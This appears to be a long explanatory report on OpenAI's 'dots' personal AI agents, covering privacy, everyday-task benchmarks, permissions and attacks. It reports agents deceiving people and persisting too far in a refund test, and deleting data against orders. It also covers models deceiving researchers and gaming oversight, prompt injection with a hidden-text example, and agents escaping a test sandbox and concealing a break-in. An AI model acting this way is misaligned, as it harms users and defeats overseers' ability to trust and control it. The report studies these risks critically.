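| Act at once | *pb* − (1 − *p*)*h* | 0.9 × $120 − 0.1 × $50 = $103 |

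The dot should ask. Acting is nearly as good on average, but it adds $5 of expected harm to avoid a $1 question. With the other numbers unchanged, the dot should switch the plan without asking only if it is more than 98% sure.

The benefit *b* doesn't appear in the comparison between acting and asking, because a user who says yes gets it either way. A saving of $1,200 would give a dot a stronger reason to raise the matter, but no reason to act without asking, at least as long as the user can answer in time.

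A deadline can change the decision. If the offer ends tonight and there is a 10% chance that the user won't see the question before then, the value of asking falls to about $96, and acting becomes the better choice. But false deadlines are an old sales trick, so a dot that believed every countdown on a shop's website would often act when it should wait.

Applying the rule to each step also makes more sense than applying it to the whole job. Reading the bill and comparing offers does almost no harm even if the user doesn't care, so the dot can do both without asking. Cancelling a contract, however, might bring a termination fee or a week without internet, and *h* has to include even unlikely outcomes. For example, a 1% chance of a $2,000 loss adds $20 to *h*. OpenAI's read-only limit on proactive research roughly follows this division.

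A dot should stay silent when the likely benefit to the user is small. If it finds a $2 coupon that the user has a 30% chance of wanting, the expected benefit is 60 cents, which is too little to justify an interruption.

The hardest number to set is probably *a*. A dollar may be fair for one message at a quiet time, but *a* is higher for the twentieth message of the day, partly because the user has begun to ignore them. A morning briefing like Pulse lowers *a* by collecting suggestions until the user chooses to read them, so the coupon might be worth including there. OpenAI also plans to let dots join meetings and answer questions proactively, which raises *a* because a needless remark interrupts everyone in the meeting.

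The estimate of *p* depends heavily on memory. Suppose the profile still lists the cheapest plan as the user's preference, but the user now works from home and cares more about a fast connection. The dot might put *p* at 99% when it is really 90%. The expected harm would then look like 50 cents instead of $5, so the dot would switch the plan without asking, leaving the user $4 worse off on average than if it had asked. An outdated profile is therefore riskier when it makes the assistant too confident than when it makes it unsure.

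It is unclear whether dots calculate anything like this. The model may judge each case from its training and instructions, and benchmarks of proactive behaviour try to measure how well such judgements turn out. OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) explains that users define what their dots may do alone, which settles some cases in advance. The rule works for the user only if all four quantities are the user's own, and a company that gains from purchases or from time spent in its app would have a reason to understate how much interruptions burden the user.

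### What the assistant can see

An assistant generally needs more information about a user to estimate better what they want. If it can see a person's bank account and email, it will ask fewer pointless questions about bills, but the company that runs it will also hold or have access to far more information about that person's life.

Connected apps supply much of this information. The campaign group Privacy International, in its settings guide *ChatGPT*, advises people to review these apps, which can give ChatGPT access to documents, calendar events and other information. In the United States, users can also connect financial accounts, and OpenAI says ChatGPT can then review their spending, balances and subscriptions. ChatGPT has a separate health feature with its own privacy and data controls.

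Separate controls help less than they might seem to, because the same fact often appears in several places. Someone who never connects their health records may still have an appointment with a cancer specialist in their calendar, a confirmation in their email and a payment to the clinic in their bank account. A model could easily infer the illness from these. Email also contains information about friends, relatives and colleagues who never agreed to let an assistant read it.

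### What OpenAI keeps and what users can delete

Regular chats stay in a user's account until the user deletes them or, at work, until the employer's retention policy removes them. According to OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT*, a deleted chat disappears from view immediately, and OpenAI schedules it for permanent deletion within 30 days. The exceptions are chats that OpenAI has already stripped of identifying details and separated from the account, and chats it must keep for security or legal reasons.

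The legal exception applied in 2025, when an American court ordered OpenAI to preserve chats it would otherwise have deleted. The order, issued during a copyright lawsuit brought by The New York Times, lasted several months. OpenAI's *Memory FAQ* warned users that recent legal developments might affect how long the company kept their data.

OpenAI may use chats and remembered information from personal accounts to improve its models if the "Improve the model for everyone" setting is on. Users can turn it off. By default, OpenAI does not train on content from its business, education and healthcare workspaces. Xcelcor's *ChatGPT dots can now sign in to websites for you* (2026) advises people to check this setting, and what their dot remembers, before they let it log in to websites for them. People may also read some conversations, and Tom's Guide's *OpenAI paid contractors to read ChatGPT conversations*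 reported on one such arrangement.

Temporary chats are the most private option. They stay out of the history and don't create memories, and OpenAI doesn't train on them unless the user saves them, though it may keep a copy for up to 30 days for safety. Locked chats, which OpenAI introduced in October 2026, hide a conversation behind a PIN but don't change how OpenAI stores it or uses it for training (Tronco, 2026, *ChatGPT now lets you lock private chats with a PIN*).

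To remove a single fact, a user may have to delete it in several places, because each control covers only part of the record:

| What the user does | What changes | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Selects "Don't mention this again" | ChatGPT refers to the fact less often | The original chat, file or email |
| Deletes a chat | OpenAI schedules the chat for deletion | Any separate saved memory or library file |
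| Deletes a saved memory | ChatGPT stops using it for personalisation | Mentions in past chats; OpenAI may keep logs for up to 30 days |
| Deletes the memory summary and turns memory off | ChatGPT loses the remembered information in the summary | Past chats and connected apps |
| Disconnects an app | ChatGPT can no longer read the app | Chats that already used its data, saved files and memories |

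A user who wants ChatGPT to forget a medical diagnosis, for example, would have to correct the summary, delete any saved memory and every chat that mentions the diagnosis, including archived ones, and remove any related files. They would also have to disconnect the mailbox that holds the doctor's letters, since OpenAI notes that turning memory off does not disconnect any apps. Even after that, according to OpenAI, app data that ChatGPT used in a chat stays stored until the user deletes that chat. OpenAI may also use limited context for safety in rare, high-risk situations, even with memory off.

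Few people will go through all of this to delete one fact. Deleting the whole account is simpler but removes everything that made the assistant useful. OpenAI's help index, *All collections*, lists guides to deleting an account and exporting its data.

### What data protection law demands

OpenAI brought dots to the European Economic Area, the United Kingdom and Switzerland on 2 December 2026, about two months after the first launch. The main data protection law in the European Economic Area is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), and Britain has a very similar one. Under the GDPR, a company needs a legal basis for using personal data, must tell people how it uses their data, and may collect only what a stated purpose requires. It must also keep the data accurate and delete it when the purpose no longer requires it.

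An assistant "built to handle everything", as OpenAI describes dots, is hard to reconcile with the rule on collecting only necessary data, because almost any detail could be useful to it one day. OpenAI can reply that users choose which apps to connect and can disconnect them. That is a reasonable answer for the user's own data, but a weaker one for data from people who write to them. The GDPR exempts individuals who handle data for purely personal purposes, but not the companies that provide the means to do so.

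Health data has stronger protection. A company usually needs explicit consent or another narrow exception to process it, and in 2022 the EU's Court of Justice held that this protection also covers data that reveal sensitive facts indirectly. Under that ruling, the calendar entry for an appointment with a cancer specialist could count as health data even though the user never opened the health feature. The accuracy rule is easier to reconcile with Dreaming, because a profile that updates itself should contain fewer outdated facts than a list of old notes.

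People in Europe can require a company to give them a copy of their data, correct errors and, in many circumstances, erase the data. The company normally has a month to respond. The right to a copy covers more than a short overview, so OpenAI's memory summary, which omits some details by design, would probably not satisfy such a request without a fuller export. California's privacy law gives residents similar rights to see, correct and delete their data, and its definition of personal information includes inferences a business draws to build a profile.

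The GDPR also lets people take their data to a competitor, but European regulators say this right covers only what users provide and what a service observes about them, not the conclusions the company draws. A user could therefore take years of chats to another assistant, but not the profile Dreaming built from them. The new assistant could build its own profile from the chats, but any corrections the user had made to the old profile might not carry over.

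## How well assistants complete everyday tasks

Casey Newton's trial showed that a dot could do useful office work for one journalist on one day, but not how often such an assistant succeeds. Researchers measure that with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test tasks with rules for scoring. Scores on everyday tasks vary widely between benchmarks. GPT-5.5, a model OpenAI released in April 2026, scores 77.4% on the company's own benchmark, LifeVal, but only 30.1 out of 100 and 34.5% on two benchmarks from other researchers.

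### LifeVal

OpenAI published *LifeVal* on 2 November 2026 and describes it as a measure of how well AI helps people with everyday tasks, "from finding childcare to managing finances and government paperwork". To choose the tasks, OpenAI started with two large datasets on how people spend their days, the American Time Use Survey and the Multinational Time Use Study. It then surveyed 3,995 people about how much they would want a personal assistant's help with particular tasks. The final set has 169 tasks, according to PyTorchKR's *OpenAI, 사람의 일상 과제를 대신 처리하는 능력을 재기 위한 LifeVal 벤치마크* (2026), which extracted the data behind OpenAI's charts.

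OpenAI also released a 16-page paper. 新智元's *今天，OpenAI发布AGI新标准！价值1.7万亿美元，接管全球80亿人类* (2026) summarises it and gives slightly different numbers (148 tasks and more than 3,800 respondents), perhaps because the paper covers a different version of the test. Respondents said what they would pay for help, and from their answers OpenAI estimated that American consumers would pay $1.7 trillion a year for a perfect assistant that did all these tasks. That is more than $6,000 per American adult and probably too high, since people tend to name larger sums in surveys than they would really spend. But the survey is a reason to think LifeVal covers what people want better than a test made of whatever is easy to score.

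In one task, the model has to go through applications for a parent's full-time nanny job and pick three candidates who know first aid, don't smoke and accept $25 to $30 an hour. Another user wants to fly from Chicago to Geneva on 9 March with at most one stop, using credit card points. Someone who had brain cancer 26 years ago is changing doctors and needs a summary of their medical records and a list of questions for the first appointment. The model can search the user's past chats and memory, browse the web, fill in forms and create documents.

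Two automatic graders, both based on GPT-5.6, score each attempt. One checks whether the model did what the task required, such as buying a ticket instead of only reporting that it had. The other looks for cheating and scores the attempt zero if it finds any. Human experts also cross-check the work in at least three rounds, 新智元 reports.

Each model attempts every task several times. OpenAI averages the scores from the attempts at each task, then averages the 169 task scores with equal weight. It ran all the models at "xhigh", a setting that lets them reason at length before they act.

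| Model | Released | LifeVal score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 49.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 73.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 77.4% |
| GPT-5.6 | July 2026 | 80.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 80.6% |

Most of the improvement came in the step from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4. GPT-5.2 was the only model that sometimes failed because it ran out of tokens, and OpenAI also trained its models during the year to use browsers, computers and connectors. The gains have shrunk with every release since. The latest was 0.6 points, equivalent to about one extra task out of 169. At "max", an even higher setting, GPT-5.6 scored 82.6% and GPT-6 Astra 82.5%, but GPT-5.6 cost about half as much to run.

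LifeVal scores may have levelled off because some of the remaining tasks or grades are faulty, or because even the newer models still lack some ability. That ability is probably not computer use. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a set of computer tasks, against 65.7% for GPT-5.6 Sol, yet LifeVal scores hardly changed. According to 新智元, GPT-6 Astra's most common remaining failure is giving wrong information or advice, which more accurate clicking wouldn't prevent.

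OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol about two weeks after LifeVal. Its announcement, *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, advertises better computer use and more professional work, but neither model seems to have a published LifeVal score yet. Their scores may not be much higher than earlier ones. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, argues in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026) that GPT-6.2 Astra solves extremely hard problems but often can't work out what the user wanted. He bases this on use and other people's reactions rather than measurement, but errands do tend to require understanding the user more than mathematical ability.

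### What an average of 80% means

It is tempting to read 80.6% as "finishes four tasks out of five". PyTorchKR warns against this because OpenAI's announcement does not define the score exactly, and it may include credit for partly finished work. Three very different assistants could all score 80%:

| How the assistant scores 80% | Share of attempts it finishes | Share of tasks it finishes three times in a row |
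|---|---|---|
| It always finishes four tasks in five and gets nowhere with the rest | 80% | 80% |
| It has an 80% chance of finishing any task, each time it tries | 80% | 51% |
| It does 80% of every task and never finishes one | 0% | 0% |

An assistant that always fails at the same tasks is easier to use than one that fails at random, because the user soon learns which tasks not to give it. If the failures are random, the user has to check everything. An assistant that never quite finishes a task can still help by filling in most of a long form, but looking up a flight without booking it doesn't help.

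OpenAI has published scores for a few individual tasks. *OpenAI 发布 LifeVal 基准* (杨, 2026) lists 93.1% for finding a kindergarten after a move, 98.0% for organising volunteers before a flood and 90.4% for planning meals for a parent with diabetes. All three are well above the overall average, so other tasks must be below it. The meal-planning score is hard to interpret without the grading rules, because the lost points could be for a forgotten side dish or for a meal that is unsafe for someone with diabetes.

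As 杨 notes, OpenAI has not released the full set of tasks, the grading code or the margins of error for its test, so nobody else can repeat it or run a competitor's model on it. The choice of graders is also a weakness, since a GPT-5.6 grader may accept a false statement that GPT-5.6 itself would make.

The examples OpenAI has shown are also mostly American, including an application for food aid in Texas and a search for a home in Luzerne County, Pennsylvania. Government forms are worth testing because, according to the paper, many poor households lose benefits they are entitled to when the paperwork is too much for them. But OpenAI has promised a personal AGI to everyone on Earth, and success with a Texan form is weak evidence that an assistant can deal with an office in Lagos or Seoul.

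### Tests in which the world changes

*VibeLifeBench* (2026), published in August by Evolvent AI and the Dots Studio of the Chinese company Xiaohongshu, covers much longer jobs. (The studio is unrelated to OpenAI's dots.) The benchmark has 200 tasks, 20 in each of ten areas such as travel, renting, personal finance and home renovation. A typical task lasts 29 simulated days. The agent works with a selection of 22 mock services, such as email, calendars, banks and airlines.

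A program moves the clock forward and feeds in events. Most reach the agent as a message from the user, a notification or a report from a service. About a fifth (1,483 of 7,453) are silent. For example, an airline's system may mark a flight as delayed without sending an alert, so the agent finds out only if it looks up the booking again.

In one task, the user is taking both parents to Japan for 20 days on a fixed budget. The mother's passport will expire too soon to meet the entry rules. The father has diabetes and must carry his insulin on board with a doctor's letter. An email that offers a faster visa for a fee is a fraud. The agent has to find all of this in the background material without being told, and keep it in mind for the whole trip.

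Fixed code then checks what the agent left behind, including bookings, calendar entries, files and sent emails. A typical task has 58 checks, and those for serious failures, such as leaking personal data or exceeding the budget, have the largest weights. The score is the share of the total weight that the agent earns, so a score of 30 does not mean it finished 30% of the tasks.

All seven models did badly. Claude Opus 5 scored highest at 32.5, then GPT-5.5 at 30.1, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.8 at 27.5 each, GLM-5.2 at 25.4, Kimi-K2.6 at 22.6 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro at 21.1. Each model did every task three times, and Claude Opus 5 reaches only 41.2 even when just the best of the three runs counts. Scores also depended heavily on the subject. GPT-5.5 scored 60.2 on shopping but 13.5 on renting.

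*Claw-Anything* (May 2026) tests whether an agent can navigate one person's digital life. Each of its 200 tasks comes with more than three months of simulated activity, averaging about 190,000 words of records and including a lot of irrelevant or contradictory material. For instance, a calendar may show a normal day while someone in a group chat mentions a problem that changes the plan. A typical task involves ten services, and 50 of the tasks also require the agent to operate a phone through its screen.

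Grading is pass or fail and depends mainly on the outcome. GPT-5.5 passed the most tasks on a single try, at 34.5%, followed by Claude Opus 4.7 at 31.8% and the Chinese model GLM-5.1 at 31.7%. On tasks that involved a phone, GPT-5.5 passed 17.3% and Claude Opus 4.7 passed 7.3%. In the most common failure, an agent found the right information but did not take the right action.

Some of the tasks are proactive, meaning the agent periodically looks through the user's accounts and has to offer a useful recommendation that nobody requested. In a side comparison using a model the paper does not name, the agent passed 25.9% of the requested tasks and 6.7% of the proactive ones. OpenAI promises this kind of help from dots, so the low proactive score is a reason for caution. The score may be somewhat too low, because the grader checks for a particular need, and an agent that noticed a different but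 real one could fail.

The newest OpenAI model in either paper is GPT-5.5. Neither paper has results for GPT-5.6, GPT-6 Astra (the model dots launched on) or GPT-6.2, though others may have tested later models since. These three would probably do better. Claude Opus 5 scored five points higher on *VibeLifeBench* than Claude Opus 4.8, but several more gains of that size would still leave a model well short of LifeVal's 80%.

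### Why the same model scores 77% and 30%

All three benchmarks include GPT-5.5, so a difference between models can't explain the gap. The software around the model may account for some of it, since the outside researchers used general-purpose harnesses rather than OpenAI's own. But differences between the tasks probably matter more.

The benchmarks differ partly in how much the agent has to find out for itself. According to 新智元, OpenAI's researchers also ran LifeVal without the extra background that normally comes with each task, and scores fell sharply. The models have trouble finding one decisive detail, such as an old remark about flights, in thousands of past messages. In the two outside benchmarks, the agent has to search like this all the time. Typing only "sort out the Japan trip" is therefore closer to the conditions of *VibeLifeBench*, while LifeVal is more like explaining the job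 fully to the assistant.

Silent changes also make tasks harder. The seven models passed only 18.5% to 32.0% of the checks that required them to update the plan after a change or recover from it. Dots may have an advantage here because they can watch a web page for changes, but somebody has to know which pages to watch. A traveller's dot, for example, will catch a change to a consulate's passport rule only if it is already monitoring that rule.

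LifeVal's published examples are mostly single requests that end in a document, a booking or a shortlist. An agent that manages a trip for a month also has to keep its plan correct after making it. On *VibeLifeBench*, every model passed a smaller share of its checks late in a task than early on. GPT-5.5 fell from 47.4% in the first third to 33.1% in the last, and Claude Opus 5 from 52.0% to 37.7%. Length alone doesn't seem to be the problem, because the number of simulated days had almost no correlation with a task's score. *VibeLifeBench* concludes that the agents mainly struggle to keep meeting all of a task's conditions as it moves from stage to stage.

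Scoring also contributes to the differences between results. Poor record-keeping caused 22% of the failed checks on *VibeLifeBench*, more than any other identified cause. The agents wrote notes, but seldom in the specific, linked form that the checks require. Many users wouldn't care about a missing ledger entry as long as the trip went well, so a score of 30 probably understates how useful the agent was. Neither outside paper reports how a human assistant would score, and a person who had to satisfy 58 hidden checks would surely miss some too.

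LifeVal's scores, by contrast, probably overstate how well assistants do everyday tasks, because OpenAI used the benchmark for a year to track its models and decide what to improve. *Claw-Anything* shows how much training for one kind of task can raise a model's score. Qwen3.5-27B, a small open model, passed 9.8% of the paper's tasks at first. After further training on 1,500 successful runs from similar simulated lives, it passed 33.5%, almost as many as GPT-5.5. OpenAI has not said that it trained its models on LifeVal's own tasks, but models developed with one test in view usually improve faster on that test than on everyday tasks in general.

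The Qwen result is also encouraging because it suggests that low scores on these benchmarks reflect a lack of practice more than a fixed limit of language models. For now, LifeVal is the better guide to how assistants handle well-explained requests. But the promise of an always-on agent that handles everything is mostly about tasks the user hands over and forgets about for a month. The outside tests are the better guide to those tasks, and the evidence that assistants can do them is much weaker.

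### How small errors add up

If each of *n* independent steps in a task succeeds with probability *p*, all of them succeed with probability *pⁿ*. An assistant that gets each step right 98% of the time would therefore get all 30 steps of a task right about 55% of the time.

An agent can complete long tasks much more often if it checks its work and retries failed steps. Suppose each step fails 2% of the time, and the agent checks every step, notices nine out of ten errors and retries those steps once. It misses the errors in 0.2% of steps. It retries the other 1.8%, and 2% of those retries fail, which adds about 0.04%. Each step then fails about 0.24% of the time, and the chance of completing 30 steps rises to 93%.

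| Reliability of each step | 10 steps | 30 steps | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 60% | 21% | 0.6% |
| 98% | 82% | 55% | 13% |
| 98%, with the check and one retry | 98% | 93% | 79% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 97% | 90% |

A month of work takes far more than 100 steps. GPT-5.5 made an average of 332 tool calls in each run of *VibeLifeBench*. If every call had to succeed, a model that got each call right 98% of the time would complete about one run in 800. Adding the check with one retry would raise that to about 46% of runs.

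Real tasks don't follow this formula exactly. Many errors are harmless, such as opening the wrong email first, and an agent often corrects them without a separate check. Other errors affect every later step, so an agent that starts with the wrong travel date will book the wrong trip even if it does everything else correctly.

Retrying also works less well when the same misunderstanding causes the failure each time, as GPT-5.5's results on *Claw-Anything* show. If it had an independent 34.5% chance on every try at every task, it would have passed about 72% of the tasks at least once in three tries, and about 4% all three times. In fact it passed 53.5% at least once and 20.0% every time. So it could do some tasks reliably, but it failed a larger group, nearly half, on every try. More attempts help mainly with the remaining third, which it passed once or twice, and even there somebody has to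 recognise which attempt was right.

Outside a test, an agent may not get a second try. It can repeat a search, but it can't take back an email to a landlord or recover a non-refundable fare by booking again. It makes sense to check most carefully just before an irreversible step, when asking for the user's approval is also most useful.

### When the task can't be done

Sometimes an assistant should give up on a task. In *How Far Will AI Assistants Go for a Refund They Can’t Get?* (2026), Vals AI, a company that tests AI models, describes a test in which six assistants tried to get a £350 refund for a train ticket after the 28-day claim period had ended. The assistants could read the live web and write emails, but Vals AI intercepted the emails and sent back simulated replies.

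Over 15 simulated days, Grok 4.7 sent 187 messages, 50 of them to the local member of parliament's office. Fable 5.1 told five organisations that the user's mother was ill and falsely blamed her illness for a late claim. Gemini 3.8 Flash invented excuses for why the user couldn't complete a bank's identity checks. Three of the assistants threatened court proceedings.

This is a single scenario, so it can't show how often assistants behave like this. But these models are newer than most of those in the two long benchmarks, and they failed in nearly the opposite way. They kept the goal in mind for two weeks and pursued it well past the point where a sensible person would have stopped. Most users would have been better served by an assistant that politely asked for an exception once, then told them the money was gone. A benchmark that gives credit only for finished tasks would count that as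 a failure, and training a model to do well on it could easily produce an assistant that persists when it should stop, for example by writing to parliament 50 times.

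## Permissions, mistakes and attacks

Since late 2026, dots have been able to log in to their users' accounts and spend money. This makes excessive persistence more dangerous than it is in an assistant that writes to parliament 50 times about a train ticket, which is mainly a nuisance. OpenAI gives users several controls over what dots do. Most of them work well against one large unwanted action, such as a payment, but less well against actions that look routine or that the user approves without reading.

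### What a dot may reach

Users can decide what a dot may do with each connected account. OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT* explains that these permissions determine when ChatGPT may read information from an account and when it may act there. A cautious user could let a dot read email but require it to ask before sending any.

The permissions restrict how ChatGPT uses its access to an account, but they don't change what the user allowed Google or Microsoft to share when connecting it. If ChatGPT's restriction fails, the wider access remains, so disconnecting an app the dot no longer needs is safer than restricting it.

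Websites have a separate setting. With "Always ask", the dot needs permission before it opens each new site. Xcelcor notes that OpenAI advises against the alternative, "Always allow". Asking limits where the dot can type and whose text it reads, but an approved site can still contain untrustworthy text, because strangers write the reviews on a shop's pages and the listings on a rental site.

Making the email connector read-only may not stop the dot from sending mail if the user also signs it in to the same mailbox through its browser. It is unclear whether OpenAI's other checks would prevent this.

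Users can also write Custom Rules for preferences that no menu offers, such as never contacting a former employer. OpenAI runs a separate check before a dot acts. If a rule is only text that the model reads, the model may follow other text instead, and the separate check then has to catch the mistake.

### Signing in and paying

Since 2 December, a dot can sign in to some websites with a login the user has saved in ChatGPT's password manager, in 1Password or on their phone. With 1Password, the user picks the login, checks the website's address and approves the sign-in. According to OpenAI, the model never receives the password, so the model can't leak it. Checking the address also helps protect against fake login pages.

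The approval covers more than it seems to, because the dot stays signed in until the session expires. Someone who lets a dot check one parcel at an online shop has also given it access to their order history and saved addresses, possibly for weeks. An attacker who can misdirect a signed-in dot doesn't need the password. Users can end a session by clearing the site's cookies in the cloud browser settings, though few will remember to. The protection doesn't cover passwords that people paste into the chat. Xcelcor suggests starting with a site where a mistake would do little harm and leaving the bank for later, which seems sensible.

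Payments have the strictest control. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026) describes a wallet that lets agents pay without seeing the card details and requires a security check for every purchase. The wallet launched on 13 November for American Pro subscribers, and *Dots opens up* (Ortiz, 2026) reports that American Plus users got it on 2 December. The user adds a card once. When the dot has prepared an order, the user reviews the items and total, chooses the card and confirms with a face or fingerprint scan. The wallet then charges the card using a payment token, which replaces the card number, and keeps a record.

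A dot therefore can't leak the card number or buy something through the wallet without the user knowing. But the scan only proves that the user approved the purchase, not that the shop is honest or that the dot chose the right printer cartridge.

Some businesses don't want AI agents as customers. In *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT Wallet to let Dots AI agents make purchases*, Steele (2026) reports that Amazon blocked Meta's assistant Muse from shopping on its site, and that United Airlines announced limits on agents the week ChatGPT Wallet launched.

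### Approvals that nobody reads

OpenAI designed dots to ask the user before making a payment or a booking. The user has to take over for the most sensitive actions, such as changing a password or transferring money. A request for approval protects the user only if they read it.

The best figures on how people handle permission requests come from programmers. In August 2026 Anthropic made automatic approval the default in its coding agent, Claude Code, and reported that users had been approving 97% of permission requests. Pipeline Mag's *Claude Code Mods Can Approve Commands Before the Classifier Sees Them* (2026) adds that human reviewers in a controlled study caught 13.6% of dangerous commands. Anthropic's classifier, a program that judges each command, blocked 89%.

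The 97% doesn't prove much, since most requests are probably harmless and should be approved. The 13.6% is more worrying because it covers requests that should have been refused. Anthropic published these figures while arguing for its classifier, and a line of code is harder to judge than a grocery order, so users of dots would probably do better. Still, at these rates a person adds little to the classifier. If the two miss dangerous commands independently, together they miss about 9.5% (0.11 × 0.864), compared with 11% for the classifier alone.

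People are more useful for questions that a classifier can't answer, such as whether they want the sofa in blue. They also need time to think about each question, so letting a dot do harmless things without asking can make the remaining approvals safer.

OpenAI plans to move in this direction with the wallet. In a statement that Steele quotes, it expects users eventually to "delegate purchases entirely to their agent" within limits on spending, categories of goods or time. This gives the user less control over each purchase but can cap the total. If a user allows $80 a week for groceries and the wallet itself enforces the limit, the user can lose at most $80 in a week, even if the user is careless or the dot makes mistakes. A person who approves 20 orders a week without reading them has no such limit.

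### Honest mistakes

An agent can do serious damage while trying to help. Lambert (2026), in *Ensuring proper AI security controls*, describes two cases. In April 2026 a company founder said that a coding agent had deleted the company's production database and all its backups with a single call to a cloud provider. Two months earlier, an agent used by Summer Yue, who works on AI at Meta, began deleting her emails in bulk and continued after she told it to stop. Neither agent was a dot, and two anecdotes can't show how often this happens.

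Lambert, who built a personal assistant for a phone, blames the design in both cases, because the control depended on the model it was supposed to control. An instruction such as "don't delete anything" is a small amount of text compared with everything the model learned in training. It can also disappear when the software shortens a long conversation to save space. Lambert instead put the restriction in the harness, which can refuse a deletion whatever the model writes.

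The same reasoning applies to stopping an agent. If a user types "stop", the model has to interpret the message, while a button in the software should work regardless of what the model does. Dots have a Pause command in their profile. They also have an Activity view that lists the steps of each current and past task. A user who sees a dot comparing flights for the wrong week can correct it before it books.

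The Activity view only helps if somebody looks at it. Xcelcor recommends checking it once a week, but an agent can empty a mailbox in minutes, so the view is more useful for finding out what happened after a quick mistake than for preventing one.

Approvals also miss many honest mistakes because the user agrees to an action without checking the facts behind it. The user may approve sending the insurance form without knowing that the dot took the number of floors from an old lease. A good approval request would show the few facts the action depends on and where they came from. Even then, the user will catch a wrong travel date much more easily than a wrong building regulation.

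### A model that misreports its work

Someone who delegates a job usually learns the result from the assistant's own report, so a false report of success is worse than an admitted failure. If a dot admits that it couldn't cancel a gym membership, the user can call the gym, but if it claims to have cancelled, the user finds out from the next bill. If an assistant failed at 20% of its tasks and hid a quarter of the failures, a user who gave it 40 tasks a month would wrongly believe that two of them were done.

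OpenAI met this problem in GPT-6.1 Astra, the model it scrapped the day before it launched dots. Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, relays a Wall Street Journal report that the company had expected the model to be much better at working without human help, the ability an always-on agent needs most. But in internal tests, the model ignored instructions, tried to deceive researchers and acted beyond its assigned tasks. Moon (2026), in *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior*, cites The New York Times as reporting that OpenAI cancelled the release because the model didn't meet its safety standards.

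*'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* (Kanchwala, 2026) cites the most specific account, from Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety. Jain said the model did worse than its predecessor on two evaluations, one on staying within what the user had authorised and one on reporting the actions it had taken. There seem to be no public figures for either, so it is unclear how much worse it did.

The decision is partly reassuring, since OpenAI's tests found the problem and the company gave up a stronger product because of it. It also shows that a more capable model isn't automatically more honest, so OpenAI can't assume its next model will be safe to put into dots just because the last one was.

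Dots launched on GPT-6 Astra. When OpenAI released the model, it warned that Astra sometimes tries to evade human monitoring, as FBC News' *OpenAI unveils Astra AI model with improved speed, new concerns* (2026) reported. In the model's system card, which describes its tests, OpenAI (2026) measures "metagaming", in which the model reasons about how people will grade, reward or monitor it instead of only doing the task. OpenAI counts a case as "oversight gaming" when the model also acts on that reasoning in a way that undermines the evaluation.

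OpenAI measures this in the reasoning that the model writes before it answers. This misses cases where the model games a test without writing about it, so the true rate could be higher. The Next Web's *OpenAI says it has overtaken Anthropic* credited OpenAI with disclosing the behaviour at launch but objected that it was selling customers a model with an unsolved problem. The objection is fair, though trying to evade a monitor during a test is quite different from lying to a user about a refund.

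Users can protect themselves by checking evidence the model didn't write, such as the shop's confirmation email or a bank statement. The Activity view would also work if the software records its entries. If the model writes them, they could contain the same false statements as its report.

### Instructions hidden in what a dot reads

In a prompt injection attack, text that the assistant reads contains instructions meant to misdirect it. Suppose a dot is searching for an apartment and opens a listing that contains an instruction, in white letters on a white background, for AI agents to email the applicant's bank statements to the landlord. The user doesn't see the instruction, but the dot reads it.

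Models are exposed to this because they process OpenAI's instructions, the user's request and the apartment listing as one sequence of tokens. Developers train models to follow the user and to treat web pages only as information, and they can label each piece of text with its source. But the model only learns a tendency to follow those labels. Its separation between commands and data is not as firm as that of a well-written database program, which stores whatever is typed into the name box as a name, even if it is a command.

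Willison, who coined the term "prompt injection" in 2022, has argued that it is most dangerous when an agent has access to private data, reads text from strangers and can send information out. A dot in normal use meets all three conditions. OpenAI's read-only limit on proactive research mostly removes the third condition, because a dot that can't send messages has fewer ways to leak what it has read. Text messaging is fairly safe from strangers because only the user can text their dot, but anyone who knows the dot's email address can write to it.

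OpenAI has several other defences, including the separate check before a dot acts and the approvals for new websites and payments. The company says its protections reduce the risk but "do not eliminate it".

How much a defence helps seems to depend heavily on where it is placed in the system. *Where the check lives* (2026) starts from the computer scientists Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 principle that a system should check that every access is authorised. The article argues that the checker therefore can't be the party it is checking, as it is when a model decides whether to obey a web page it has just read.

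The article reports an experiment with CapScope, a harness from Peking University, that compared two defences against 75 injected attacks. One was a denylist, which blocks forbidden actions by name. It let 46 attacks (61%) through, probably because a list of names can't cover every way of doing the same thing. The other gave the agent only specific permissions, which the software created outside the text the model reads. An attack could still mislead the model, but the model couldn't give itself new permissions. Only 3 attacks (4%) succeeded, but this design was slower, averaging 316 seconds compared with 145.

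Seventy-five attacks is a small sample, and the true rate for the stricter design could be anywhere from about 1% to 11%. Real attackers can also study a defence and rewrite their text until it works. Even if the rate stayed at 4%, it would be too high for a popular product, because sending email costs almost nothing. Somebody who reached a million dots with one malicious message would succeed with about 40,000. OpenAI doesn't seem to have published an attack success rate for dots, which may do better or worse than CapScope.

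Narrow permissions are also hard to combine with what OpenAI promises. A dot that only checks the price of one TV could work with permission to read two web pages. But nobody can list in advance the permissions a dot will need to give help its user hasn't asked for yet. The broader the job, the more the user depends on the model's judgement about what it reads.

Memory could make an attack last longer. If a dot saved a false instruction from a web page in its memory, it might follow that instruction again weeks after the page had gone. Users would have trouble removing the instruction, because OpenAI says they currently can't view or delete individual dot memories.

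### The July break-in

In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity test escaped their closed test environment and, without being asked to, broke into Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models. The Next Web reports that hundreds of agents coordinated through a hidden message board and worked together to conceal what they had done. In its August report *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, METR, an independent evaluator, counted about 1,200 agents on the board and about 700 in the attack. METR concluded that the agents' main motive was apparently to learn how the test was scored.

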